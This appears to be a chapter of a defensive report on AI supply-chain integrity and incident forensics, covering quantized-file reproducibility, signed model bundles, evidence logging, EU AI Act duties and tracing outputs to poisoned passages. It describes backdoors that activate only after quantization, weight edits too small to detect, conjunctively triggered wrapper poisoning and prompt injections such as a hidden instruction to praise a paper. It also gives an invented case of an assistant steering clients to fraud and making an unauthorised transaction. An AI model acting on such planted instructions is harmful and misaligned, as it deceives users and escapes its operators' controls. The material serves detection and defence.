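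SPDX's two licence links are useful for fine-tuned models because a publisher may declare a more permissive licence than the base model's licence allows.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) in CycloneDX format for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool from OWASP, a software-security foundation, that collects the information from each model's repository. A licence appeared in 73% of the AIBOMs, datasets in 39%, hyperparameters in 25% and known limitations in 17%. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

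The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, which is hard to interpret because the tool awards 20 points for basic fields that every valid file contains. The tool also found no statement of intended use for any of the models, although many publishers write one, so it evidently missed some of the information. The figures for licences and datasets are more reliable because Hugging Face has standard fields for both.

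A complete AIBOM can still be false because the tool copies what the publisher wrote, and a publisher can falsely name a respected base model or leave out an embarrassing dataset. A signature would rule out later edits by someone else, but not false statements by the publisher.

A record made by the training system is better evidence than one typed in afterwards. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that records the hashes of the datasets and the model during training and signs the result. An outsider who has the same dataset can compare its hash with the record, but still has to trust the training system. A claimed base model is easier to check, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay numerically close to those of its base model. If the two sets of weights show no resemblance, the publisher should explain why.

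### Rebuilding a quantized model

Most people who run an open model on their own computer use a quantized version, often made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's OMS signature covers the original files but not the quantized version.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai measured how many popular quantized files an outsider could rebuild exactly. They call this share the Independent Verifiability Rate (IVR):

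IVR = files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit ÷ files examined

Researchers took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two that contained no GGUF weights, and examined one file from each of the others. They counted a file as verifiable only if its publisher had disclosed the source weights, the version of the quantization program, any calibration data, and the environment in which the program was built, such as the compiler and type of processor. None of the 198 files met these criteria.

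None of the 198 files passed, which was almost inevitable because the test required a full description of the build environment. GGUF has no field for this, and no publisher described it fully on their model pages. The source weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the files, and some files could still be rebuilt by guessing the missing settings.

#### How the build environment changes the weights

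Quantization replaces each group of weights with small whole numbers and a shared scale. With a scale of 0.05, for example, the number 7 represents a weight of 0.35. The program tries different scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales give almost the same error, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program keeps.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the computer rounds the product before subtracting, it gets 1.02 − 1.02 = 0. If it multiplies and subtracts in one operation and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0001. Many processors support this combined operation, and the compiler determines whether a program uses it.

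Liu and Tsai quantized the same weights on an ARM computer and an x86 one, the two main processor families. With the default settings, the files differed for three of the four quantization types, but all four matched when they turned off the combined operation. Turning it off had no measurable effect on the model's quality in the one configuration they tested.

#### Seven of eight files

They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Qwen models. One publisher had made all eight and had disclosed more than most, including the source weights, the calibration data and the program version. Liu and Tsai could reproduce one of the eight using only the information on the model pages.

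The two missing settings were whether the program had used the combined operation and which number format the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. The second can be read from the published file. With both settings, seven of the eight files matched on the x86 computer and five on the ARM one. The comparison covered only the weights, because the program writes local folder names into the descriptive data. None of the six configurations tested reproduced the eighth file, which came from an older version of the program whose output depends on more details of the machine that built it.

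A publisher also has to release the calibration data itself, which measures how much each weight matters and is made by running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai repeated the measurements for one model with the same text, none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The values typically differed by about 0.005%, yet using the new ones changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

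#### What a signature on the quantized file proves

A signature on a quantized file shows who released it, but doesn't connect the file to the original developer's weights. Liu and Tsai recommend signing a list of everything that went into the file: the hashes of the source weights and calibration data, the number formats, the program version and the build settings. Outsiders could then rebuild the file and publish their results in a transparency log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat the work.

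Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a similar record. It would include hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program, along with the error quantization introduced in each layer. It would not include the calibration data or enough detail for an outsider to recreate the build on another machine. Sharif submitted the proposal as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it as a standard.

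Sharif suggests rejecting a quantized model if the error in any layer is unusually large, which would catch crude tampering. However, Liu and Tsai changed a model's next word in two of three tests using edits too small for their own statistical checks to detect. They also estimate that about two million small, randomly placed edits to a model with 1.5 billion weights could pass as ordinary differences between builds. An exact rebuild would reveal any of these edits.

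Even an exact rebuild proves only that someone quantized the given weights honestly. An attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. Anyone who quantizes these weights honestly will reproduce the malicious model and match its hash. Sharif cites 2025 research reporting an 88.7% success rate for this kind of attack. Liu and Tsai tried one published version on a small model and could not make it work, but they describe the run as preliminary. Safety tests should therefore use the quantized file that customers will run.

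The rebuilding trials covered five repositories from one publisher and one quantization program, llama.cpp, running on ordinary processors. Methods that quantize on graphics processors may be harder to reproduce. A simpler option for a company that can download the signed original weights is to quantize them itself. This takes disk space and some processing time but removes the need to trust a stranger's conversion.

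### Checking a sample of the blocks

A verifier who cannot rebuild a whole file could rebuild randomly chosen blocks and compare those. If someone has altered m of the N blocks, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

If 10 of 1,000 blocks are altered, each random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 299 checks all miss is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. This calculation allows the same block to be checked more than once. A verifier who never repeats a block needs only 258 checks for the same chance.

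Sampling is poor at detecting small changes. If only one of 1,000 blocks is altered, the verifier has to check 950 different blocks for the same 95% chance of finding it. In Liu and Tsai's example, a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks, and if 100 of them are altered, about 810,000 checks are enough. The verifier also needs authentic source weights for each block, which may mean downloading the whole original model anyway. Sampling is reasonable for detecting widespread damage, but a full rebuild is the better test for a deliberate, targeted edit.

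### Changing the answers without changing the weights

An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the wrapper, the code that puts a customer's question into a prompt template and formats the model's reply. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng tested this attack with fifteen models. Their wrapper added text to the reply only if hidden values in the wrapper and its settings file matched. Someone who inspected either file alone could easily miss the connection.

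The attack succeeded 91–100% of the time in the five models of the main test. Accuracy hardly changed on most standard tests (on one opinion-classification test, it fell from 91.3% to 90.8%), so a company that checked only accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

When a signature covered only the weights, the attack's measured success rate was still 75–82%. The signature probably didn't cause the drop, since it has no effect on the wrapper. The way the experiment processed replies is a likelier cause. Even signing the whole release does not help if the publisher is the attacker, because the publisher can sign the malicious wrapper too.

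The experiment used harmless additions such as banners and disclaimers. The attack also needed a secret value in the settings of the running system, so an outsider would need either help from someone with access or a simpler, more visible trigger. A company can avoid most of this risk by writing its own wrapper, which for a customer-service assistant may be a few hundred lines of code.

### Accepting a downloaded model

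The appliance company could use this checklist before it puts a downloaded model into its assistant:

1. **Fix the version.** Record the repository's exact revision and the hash of every file. Download the files to an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys.

2. **Verify the signature.** Get the expected signer's identity from somewhere other than the model's page. If the publisher doesn't sign its models, compare the hashes with a copy from another official source and record that the origin is unconfirmed.

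3. **Choose a format that holds only data.** Download the safetensors version and set `use_safetensors=True`, so that the library cannot fall back to a pickle file. If there is only a pickle file, scan it and treat a missing result as a failure. Then load it with the restricted loader on the isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and delete the original from the deployment folder.

4. **Review any code.** Leave `trust_remote_code` off. If the model needs custom code, have a programmer read it, and keep the approved copy in the company's own repository. Do the same for prompt templates, wrappers and settings files.

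5. **Trace the parents.** List the base model, datasets and licences, and check them for known problems. Mark each entry as verified by hash, signed by a named party or merely declared. Ask the publisher about gaps, and reject the model if a missing answer would prevent the company from using it legally.

6. **Deal with quantization.** Quantize the signed original if possible. Otherwise, rebuild the published file or look for someone independent who has done so. If neither is possible, use a publisher the company has reason to trust and record that nobody has checked the conversion.

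7. **Test the version that will run.** Use the final quantized model with its real template and wrapper. Include questions about dangerous uses of appliances, and compare the answers with those from the original weights. A large difference needs an explanation before release.

8. **Approve the complete bundle.** Sign the weights, tokenizer, templates, wrapper and settings together with the company's own key, and configure the server to load only that approved version. Repeat the affected checks whenever a file changes, and keep the scan results, even if they were clean.

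## Keeping the evidence an investigation will need

Signed releases, lock files and scan results show what a company shipped. If the appliance assistant tells a customer to put a metal tray in the microwave, an investigator also needs a record of the text the model received, the passages it retrieved and the release that was running. Some of this disappears within seconds unless the company has arranged to save it.

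### Two meanings of "AI forensics"

Investigators use AI to sort seized files and recover deleted ones, and much of the literature calls this AI forensics. The term can also mean investigating an AI system that may have caused harm. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, gave the first working definition in this second sense. They wanted methods for collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about "failures in AI-enabled systems" that would hold up in court.

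They divided the field by whether the investigator examines the training process and data, the hardware and software that host the system, the application around the model, or the model itself. One task is to confirm that the model under investigation is authentic. They considered hashes more reliable for this than watermarks, which are identifying marks hidden in a model, because an attacker can forge or tamper with a watermark.

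The definition now looks narrow because, as Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALC*, it leaves out systems that worked as designed while someone used them to commit a crime. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, add that the 2019 scheme includes little about retrieved documents or the actions of AI agents, which feature in most recent incidents. They organise an investigation by what the investigator can access.

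### One incident, three investigators

An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights, training data and training records. Grey-box access covers the deployed application, including its logs, prompts, documents and tool calls, but not the model's internals. With black-box access, the investigator sees only inputs and outputs.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented incident. A financial advisory firm uses another company's AI assistant, which can search a store of documents and carry out transactions. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, a model update, a weakness in the transaction controls, or a prompt injection, which is text planted for the model to read and follow as an instruction.

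| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (white-box) | Weights, fine-tuning data, training configuration | Links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples | High |
| Advisory firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, client history, documents, tool calls, records of policy checks | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
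| Regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over | The assistant steered clients systematically, for an unknown reason | Low |

By the time the regulator asks about the original model, the provider has updated it, so the regulator has to experiment on a surrogate, a substitute model that imitates the original. Those experiments can't show whether the fault lay in the original model's weights or in the text it received.

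The firm found that the policy checks ran as configured, but this doesn't show that the rules were adequate. An unauthorised transaction still went through, so someone needs to examine the rules themselves.

More access doesn't always justify more confidence. The provider's conclusion depends on training-data attribution, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe as often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce. A firm with complete logs could sometimes make a stronger case, for example by removing one document, rerunning the same request many times and finding that the bad advice never recurs. The incident is fictional, so it illustrates the framework but doesn't test it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not yet tried their workflow on a collection of real investigations.

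### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the shortest-lived evidence first, following an "order of volatility" set out in an internet guideline, RFC 3227. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems:

| | Evidence | How long it lasts | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate calculations | Less than one request, in some cases | Whoever runs the model, with tools installed beforehand |
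| 2 | Assembled context: all the text given to the model | One request, unless logged | Whoever runs the application |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Until delivery, unless captured | Whoever runs the application |
| 4 | Memory of the serving software | Until overwritten or restarted | Whoever runs the server |
| 5 | Serving logs | Until deleted, if they exist | The firm or the provider |
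| 6 | Document store used for retrieval | Until the next edit | The firm |
| 7 | Saved agent actions and memory | As long as the software keeps them | The firm |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | Stable | The provider |
| 9 | Training data and history | Most stable | The original developer |

The evidence that lasts longest is often the best for explaining the cause, but it is usually the hardest for the injured party to get. The customer with the damaged microwave may have only a screenshot, while the appliance company has the prompt and the manual, and the base model's developer has the training data.

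The assembled context is the most important item to log, because an investigator cannot recompute a lost prompt. Losing the accelerator memory matters less, even though it is at the top of the list, because an investigator who has the weights, the input and the settings can recompute the intermediate values, apart from small rounding differences.

Deletion schedules can change this default order. For example, a provider may delete a retired model's weights while the firm still has six months of logs. Soon after an incident, someone should therefore list when each kind of evidence will be deleted and suspend those deletions, starting with the earliest.

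### A minimum log record

For each answer, the appliance assistant could save the following record, shown here with invented values:

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Request number and times | r-20931, received 14:32:07 UTC, answered 14:32:11 | Matches the record to other logs |
| Assembled prompt | System instructions, earlier messages and the question, in full | Shows exactly what the model received |
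| Retrieved documents | Microwave manual, revision 6, passage 12, with text and hash | Reveals a wrong or altered source |
| Model release | Hash of the signed manifest and of the container image | Identifies the weights, adapter, tokenizer and software |
| Configuration | Hash of the serving settings, route B | Shows which version this customer reached |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 4471 | Allows a close replay |
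| Tool calls | Warranty lookup, with inputs, result and permission check | Shows what the assistant did besides answering |
| Output | Text before and after filtering | Separates the model's errors from the filter's |

A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly by chance. The temperature controls how often it picks a less likely piece, and the seed is the number that starts the random choices. The company should save the assembled prompt even if it already stores the template and the customer's question, because the code that combines them may have caused the fault.

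In a replay, the investigator runs the system again on the preserved inputs and settings. The answer may still differ because a busy server processes requests in groups, and the grouping can change the rounding, so she should repeat the request many times. If the dangerous answer appears in 2% of runs, she has an 18% chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs and needs 149 runs for a 95% chance. Failing to reproduce an answer in ten attempts is therefore weak evidence that the system never gave it.

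A replay should also feed the model the saved tool results instead of calling the live tools. Otherwise, replaying the financial adviser's last request could repeat the unauthorised transaction.

### Proving which version ran

With this record and an archive of past releases, an investigator can connect an answer to particular files:

1. Find the archived manifest whose hash appears in the log record.
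2. Verify the archived files against the signed manifest. This identifies the release that the company approved.
3. Compare the release's lock file with the packages in the archived container image.
4. Check the hash that the server recorded when it loaded the model.
5. Use the routing configuration to confirm that the customer's request went to that server.

The fourth step is the most likely to fail. If the logging code copies the release hash from a settings file, it will keep recording the approved version after an intruder swaps the weights. The server should compute the hash from the files it loads and send the result to a separate machine. Similarly, the container image is better evidence of the installed packages than the lock file.

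A company that rents a model through an online interface can't follow these steps. It may receive a version name with each answer, but the provider can change the weights, hidden instructions or routing without changing that name. If the investigator replays the microwave question a month later and gets safe advice, she can't tell whether the dangerous answer was rare or the provider has changed the model.

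Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the model version, configuration and retrieved data that produced it. Until providers offer this, a customer can request a fixed, dated version of the model where one is available and log every version name it receives. It can also ask the model the same twenty questions every day and keep the answers. A sudden change in the answers gives an approximate date for an update but doesn't show what the update changed. The contract can require the provider to announce updates and to keep the weights of retired models for an agreed period.

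### Custody of data that keeps changing

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence, with proof that nobody altered it. To preserve a file that doesn't change, such as model weights, the investigator hashes it on collection, stores a protected copy, works on a second copy and records every transfer.

This procedure is not enough for a document store that staff edit every day. Suppose the assistant gives the bad advice on Monday, an employee corrects the manual on Tuesday and the investigator copies the store on Wednesday. Her copy is authentic and has a perfect custody record, but it contains the wrong version. If the company logged only the passage's hash, she can show that the text has changed but can't recover the original. She needs either the original text or an older snapshot of the store and a record of every edit since. She needs the same records for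 an agent's memory.

The logs also need protection, since the people who run the system may have reason to edit them. One method links each record to the one before:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, hash(recordᵢ))

In a hash chain of log records, changing an old record changes every later hash. The company still has to send the latest hash to an outside party regularly, because otherwise it could rewrite the whole chain undetected. Even then, the chain can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

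### What logging costs

Text logs take little storage. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and each record takes 40 KB, six months of logs fill about 73 GB, roughly half the size of a 140 GB model. The company can reduce this by storing each manual passage once and referring to it by hash. Archiving a full 140 GB model every month takes about 1.7 TB a year, but if only the adapter changes, the company needs only one copy of the base weights.

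Saving the model's intermediate calculations for every request is impractical. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte values per layer produces 1.3 MB for each token (a unit of text). An 8,000-token request would need 10.5 GB, and 10,000 such requests a day would need about 105 TB. Recomputing these values for the few requests under investigation makes more sense.

The greater drawback of a full log is the risk to privacy. Customers type addresses, account numbers and medical details into chatbots, and the log stores them all in one place, where a thief could find them. The company can encrypt the log, restrict access to a few named people and delete records on a schedule, except those that an investigation needs. Removing names before storage protects customers better, but the investigator then can't replay the exact prompt the model received. A reasonable compromise is to give ordinary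 staff a redacted copy and keep the original sealed for a limited time.

Deleting a record's text does not break the linked log, because the chain needs only the record's hash. However, someone could recover a short deleted message by guessing it and checking each guess against the hash. The software should therefore add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

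### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require logs for "high-risk" systems. Most of these are either systems for uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed the logging duties, which would otherwise have applied to the Annex III uses from August 2026.

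| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | The provider, which puts the system on the market, keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system, keeps the logs under its control for at least six months and reports serious incidents to the provider and the authorities | Same dates |
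| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities and investigates them | 2 August 2026 |

Article 73 probably binds few providers, if any, before December 2027, despite its earlier start date. The rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, and systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

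artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines. A provider must report within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, or within 10 if someone has died. It has only two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but it has to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A company should therefore preserve the faulty version before it tests a repair.

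A deployer that cannot reach the provider must make the report itself, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Under the amended act, reports on some systems go to the EU's AI Office. These include many systems in which one company makes both the general-purpose model and the application. The office can also order companies it supervises to keep data. The European Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025, but it had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress in 2026.

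The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the act does not specify which data to log, although Article 12 sets a minimum for systems that identify people remotely by face or other physical traits. A provider could therefore keep event logs that omit the assembled prompt, and an investigator would struggle to use them.

Six months may also be too short. The attack on LiteLLM began with a key exposed 147 days before the malicious release, so six-month logs would have covered it with about five weeks to spare. Poisoned training data could take much longer to cause visible harm. Data-protection law can shorten the retention period, so a company that wants to keep personal data longer needs a documented reason.

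The invented financial adviser might fall outside these duties, since Annex III covers credit scoring and some insurance decisions but not investment advice in general. A website chatbot about microwaves probably falls outside them too. The companies running these systems would still need the records to find out what went wrong.

### Which evidence existing methods can analyse

Staeves and colleagues listed the artifacts that an AI system leaves behind at seven stages of its life, from planning to use. They matched these artifacts with questions that an investigator might ask and judged whether current forensic techniques could answer them:

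| Techniques | Questions |
|---|---|
| Established | Who was accountable? When did the abnormal behaviour start? Where did the data come from? Did someone replace the model during deployment? What did the user and the AI system do? |
| Established, with adaptation | What condition was the data in on arrival? How did it change during preparation? Where was the software meant to run? |
| New ones needed | How did the data or training settings affect the model? What can the model do? Did it memorise particular content? Is it a stolen copy? Which input led to an action? Is this recording a deepfake? |

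Investigators seldom have trouble collecting the artifacts. None of the sample cases needed an entirely new collection method, but accelerator memory is harder than this suggests because current tools can rarely recover it.

Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with audits, test results and version histories, which need no special AI techniques, and examining the model itself only as a last resort. That order is sensible for the analysis, but the model's weights still need to be preserved at the start because the provider may otherwise delete them before anyone examines them.

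Staeves and colleagues tested their list on the US investigation of a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. All 30 AI-related artifacts in the public file fitted the scheme, and many were ordinary company policies, such as those on driver training and phone use. One car crash is a limited test for a scheme that also has to cover chatbots and agents, and they acknowledge that the list may be incomplete for other systems.

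Staeves and colleagues are also more cautious than Dehghantanha and Homayoun about tracing behaviour to training data. In the financial-adviser example, the provider reaches a high-confidence finding this way, whereas Staeves and colleagues say new techniques are needed to determine how data affects a model. They note that nobody has evaluated explainable-AI methods for forensic use or measured the uncertainty in their results. Their caution is justified until someone measures how often these methods identify the wrong cause.

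With the unauthorised transaction, too, established techniques can show that the assistant called the transaction tool, when it did so and with what instructions, but they can't reliably show which part of the prompt or which retrieved document led to the call.

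## Tracing an output to the inputs that caused it

A good log records everything the appliance assistant received before it recommended a metal tray in the microwave. The investigator then has to find out which part of that input produced the advice. Feature attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. These parts, called features, can be numbers in a table, pixels or passages of text.

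Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that researchers built most of these methods to explain how models behave in general, not to reconstruct one past incident. An investigator should therefore treat the methods' results as leads to test.

### Shapley values

A bank's fraud model is easier to start with than a chatbot because it returns a single score. Suppose a customer pays a new recipient (feature A) from a new phone (feature B), and the bank blocks the payment because the model scores it at 0.90. The investigator runs the model on all four combinations of the two features and gets 0.10 with neither, 0.40 with only A, 0.20 with only B and 0.90 with both.

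The two features together raise the score by 0.80. On their own they raise it by only 0.30 and 0.10, and the remaining 0.40 appears only when both are present. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, proposed a way to divide such a joint gain in 1953. Add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one contributes:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 | 0.50 |
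| B, then A | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The shares always sum to the total rise, here 0.80. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The function v gives the model's score when only the features in a set are present, so the second bracket is the amount i adds to the score when it joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

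Twenty features have about a million combinations, and 78 have about 3 × 10²³. SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, makes the calculation practical. It can compute exact values quickly for models built from decision trees, and it estimates them from a sample of combinations for most others.

#### Choosing the baseline

A model needs a value for every feature, so an investigator can't delete a feature and must replace its value with one from a comparison case, called the baseline. In the example, the baseline was a payment to a familiar recipient from a familiar phone.

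If this customer always pays from a borrowed phone, her usual payment already has feature B and scores 0.20. Against that baseline, A contributes the whole rise of 0.70 and B contributes nothing. SHAP software often averages over a set of past payments instead. If half of those payments came from new phones, A contributes 0.60 and B contributes 0.15.

| Baseline | Starting score | Share of A | Share of B |
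|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar recipient and phone | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Familiar recipient, new phone | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| An equal mix of both | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

All three rows are correct, but each compares the blocked payment with a different baseline. If the customer asks why the bank blocked her this time, her own usual payments are the fairest comparison. A report that gives SHAP values without the baseline is incomplete, and an opposing lawyer could produce different numbers from the same model by choosing another baseline.

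Replacing features one at a time can also create impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model still scores these cases, and those scores affect the result.

### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, published in 2016, approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single input:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of features switched off.
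2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a linear model, which adds up a fixed amount for each feature present.
5. Read those amounts as the features' contributions.

With equal weight on the four fraud cases, the linear model gives 0.50 to A and 0.30 to B, the same as the Shapley values. However, it is off by 0.10 on each of the four scores, because a sum of fixed amounts can't represent two features reinforcing each other. If the case with neither feature gets almost no weight, the contributions become 0.70 and 0.50. The investigator therefore has to report the choice of weighting in step 3, as with a baseline.

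Integrated gradients, from 2017, uses the model's internals. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input value changes slightly. The gradient at the original input can mislead: once a score is close to its maximum, even the feature that put it there may have a gradient near zero. The method therefore follows the score all the way up from a baseline:

1. Choose a baseline x′, such as a black image or a blank text.
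2. Move from x′ to the real input x in small equal steps.
3. Compute each feature's gradient at every step and average them.
4. Multiply the average by the difference between the feature's real and baseline values.

In symbols, with F as the model and α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Applying this to the fraud case requires a score that varies smoothly between the four combinations, such as 0.10 + 0.30a + 0.10b + 0.40ab. Both features grow together along the path, so the gradient for A rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and averages 0.50. The gradient for B averages 0.30. The three methods agree here because the example is simple, but they often disagree when there are more features.

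| Method | Access needed | Computation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Inputs and a score | Every combination, or a sample; fast for decision trees | Baseline values are a fair stand-in for a missing feature |
| LIME | Inputs and a score | Typically hundreds or thousands of runs | A simple sum describes the model well near this input |
| Integrated gradients | The weights of a model that has gradients | Typically 20 to 300 steps | The inputs along the path are ones the model handles sensibly |

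Integrated gradients relies on intermediate points between a baseline and the actual input, which is awkward for text because a point halfway between two words is not a word. Decision trees have no useful gradients, so a bank whose fraud model consists of trees would use SHAP.

### Finding the passage behind an answer

For a language model, the investigator can treat each retrieved passage as a feature. The score is then the probability that the model produces the same answer when it receives only some of the passages. Researchers call this context tracing.

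Removing each passage in turn and measuring how far the output's probability drops can miss passages that repeat each other. If two manuals both say that metal trays are safe, removing either one changes little, so neither appears to have caused the output. Giving the model one passage at a time avoids this problem but can miss passages that produce the advice only in combination, such as one that says the tray suits every oven in the range and another that lists the microwave as part of that range. Shapley values handle both cases but take too long to compute with hundreds of passages.

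*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by searching in groups. It divides the passages into a few groups, scores each one, keeps the best and splits those in half, repeating the process until a fixed number of single passages remain, normally five. It scores each group with Shapley values and both shortcuts, and uses the highest of the three scores.

One test of the method used 100 long documents from each of three collections, with average lengths of 10,600 to 18,400 words, cut into 100-word passages. An instruction to give a particular wrong answer was inserted at five random places. A separate test planted five false passages per question in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the model received the 50 passages that best matched the question.

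AttnTrace, a later method from the same group, uses the model's attention weights, which measure how much each piece of the output draws on each piece of the input. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in *AttnTrace* that averaging these weights over a whole passage works poorly because they concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, and spread out when several passages support the same answer. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of the passages, so that the passages responsible for the output appear together less often.

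In the table below, precision is the share of named passages that were malicious. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024.

| Method | Precision, inserted instructions | Seconds per case | Precision, false passages | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 |
| One passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 | 0.74–0.87 | 2 |
| ContextCite (a version of LIME) | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–180 |
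| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 19–44 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–9 |

The test puts removing one passage at a time at an unusual disadvantage, because four copies of the instruction always remained. It equally favors trying each passage alone, since any planted text could produce the output by itself. When the attack needed two texts together, trying passages alone found 14% of the inserted instructions on GPT-4o-mini, while TracLLM found 95%. However, trying each passage alone takes a few seconds and is a sensible first step.

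These methods rank passages but do not determine whether any of them caused the mistake. TracLLM returns five passages even if only one is malicious, and in that case its precision fell to 0.24. It would also return five if the model had made the mistake from memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) therefore compares passage scores with a run that has no context, to see how much of the answer the model could have given anyway.

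Investigators can't read the attention weights of a closed model, so Wang and colleagues used Llama as a substitute when tracing answers from closed models, including GPT-5. Their method, AttnTrace, found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's answers, and removing the five passages it identified cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. They also had GPT-4o-mini review a real 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. The model strongly recommended acceptance, and AttnTrace located the instruction in 36 seconds.

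Asking the model which passages it used takes less computation, but an attacker can easily sabotage its answer. When Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage" to the false texts in one collection, the precision of GPT-4o's citations fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

#### Using another model as the judge

RAGForensics, described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), shows a language model the question, the wrong answer and one retrieved passage at a time. It asks whether the passage makes that answer more likely, regardless of whether the passage is true. The software removes the passages that do, retrieves replacements and repeats the check until all the retrieved passages pass. It needs no access to the assistant's internals.

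Tests of the tracing method covered three kinds of attack and three text collections, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. The method classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. After removing the suspect passages, the investigator asks the original question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, those passages were not the cause, and the model probably learned the error in training.

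The judge checks whether a text agrees with the wrong answer, so it would also flag a legitimate manual with a misprint. Finding the misprint is useful in an investigation, but calling the manual "poisoned" in the report would be inaccurate. RAGForensics also can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors, because it needs a specific wrong answer to check against.

RAGForensics also fails when an attacker deliberately hides the connection between passage and answer, according to *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. In its first tests, RAGForensics had still classified at least 96% of passages correctly when attackers put the right answer inside the false text. The researchers' replacement, RAGOrigin, combines three measures: how closely the passage matches the question in the search index, how closely its meaning matches,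 and how much it raises the chance of the wrong answer. It then sorts the passages into two clusters, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. They tested it on 15 attacks and seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers only inserted instructions. It first finds the segments that contain the instruction, then those that contain the data that instruction refers to. It would miss a false statement in a manual because the statement contains no instruction.

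#### Following an instruction through an agent's actions

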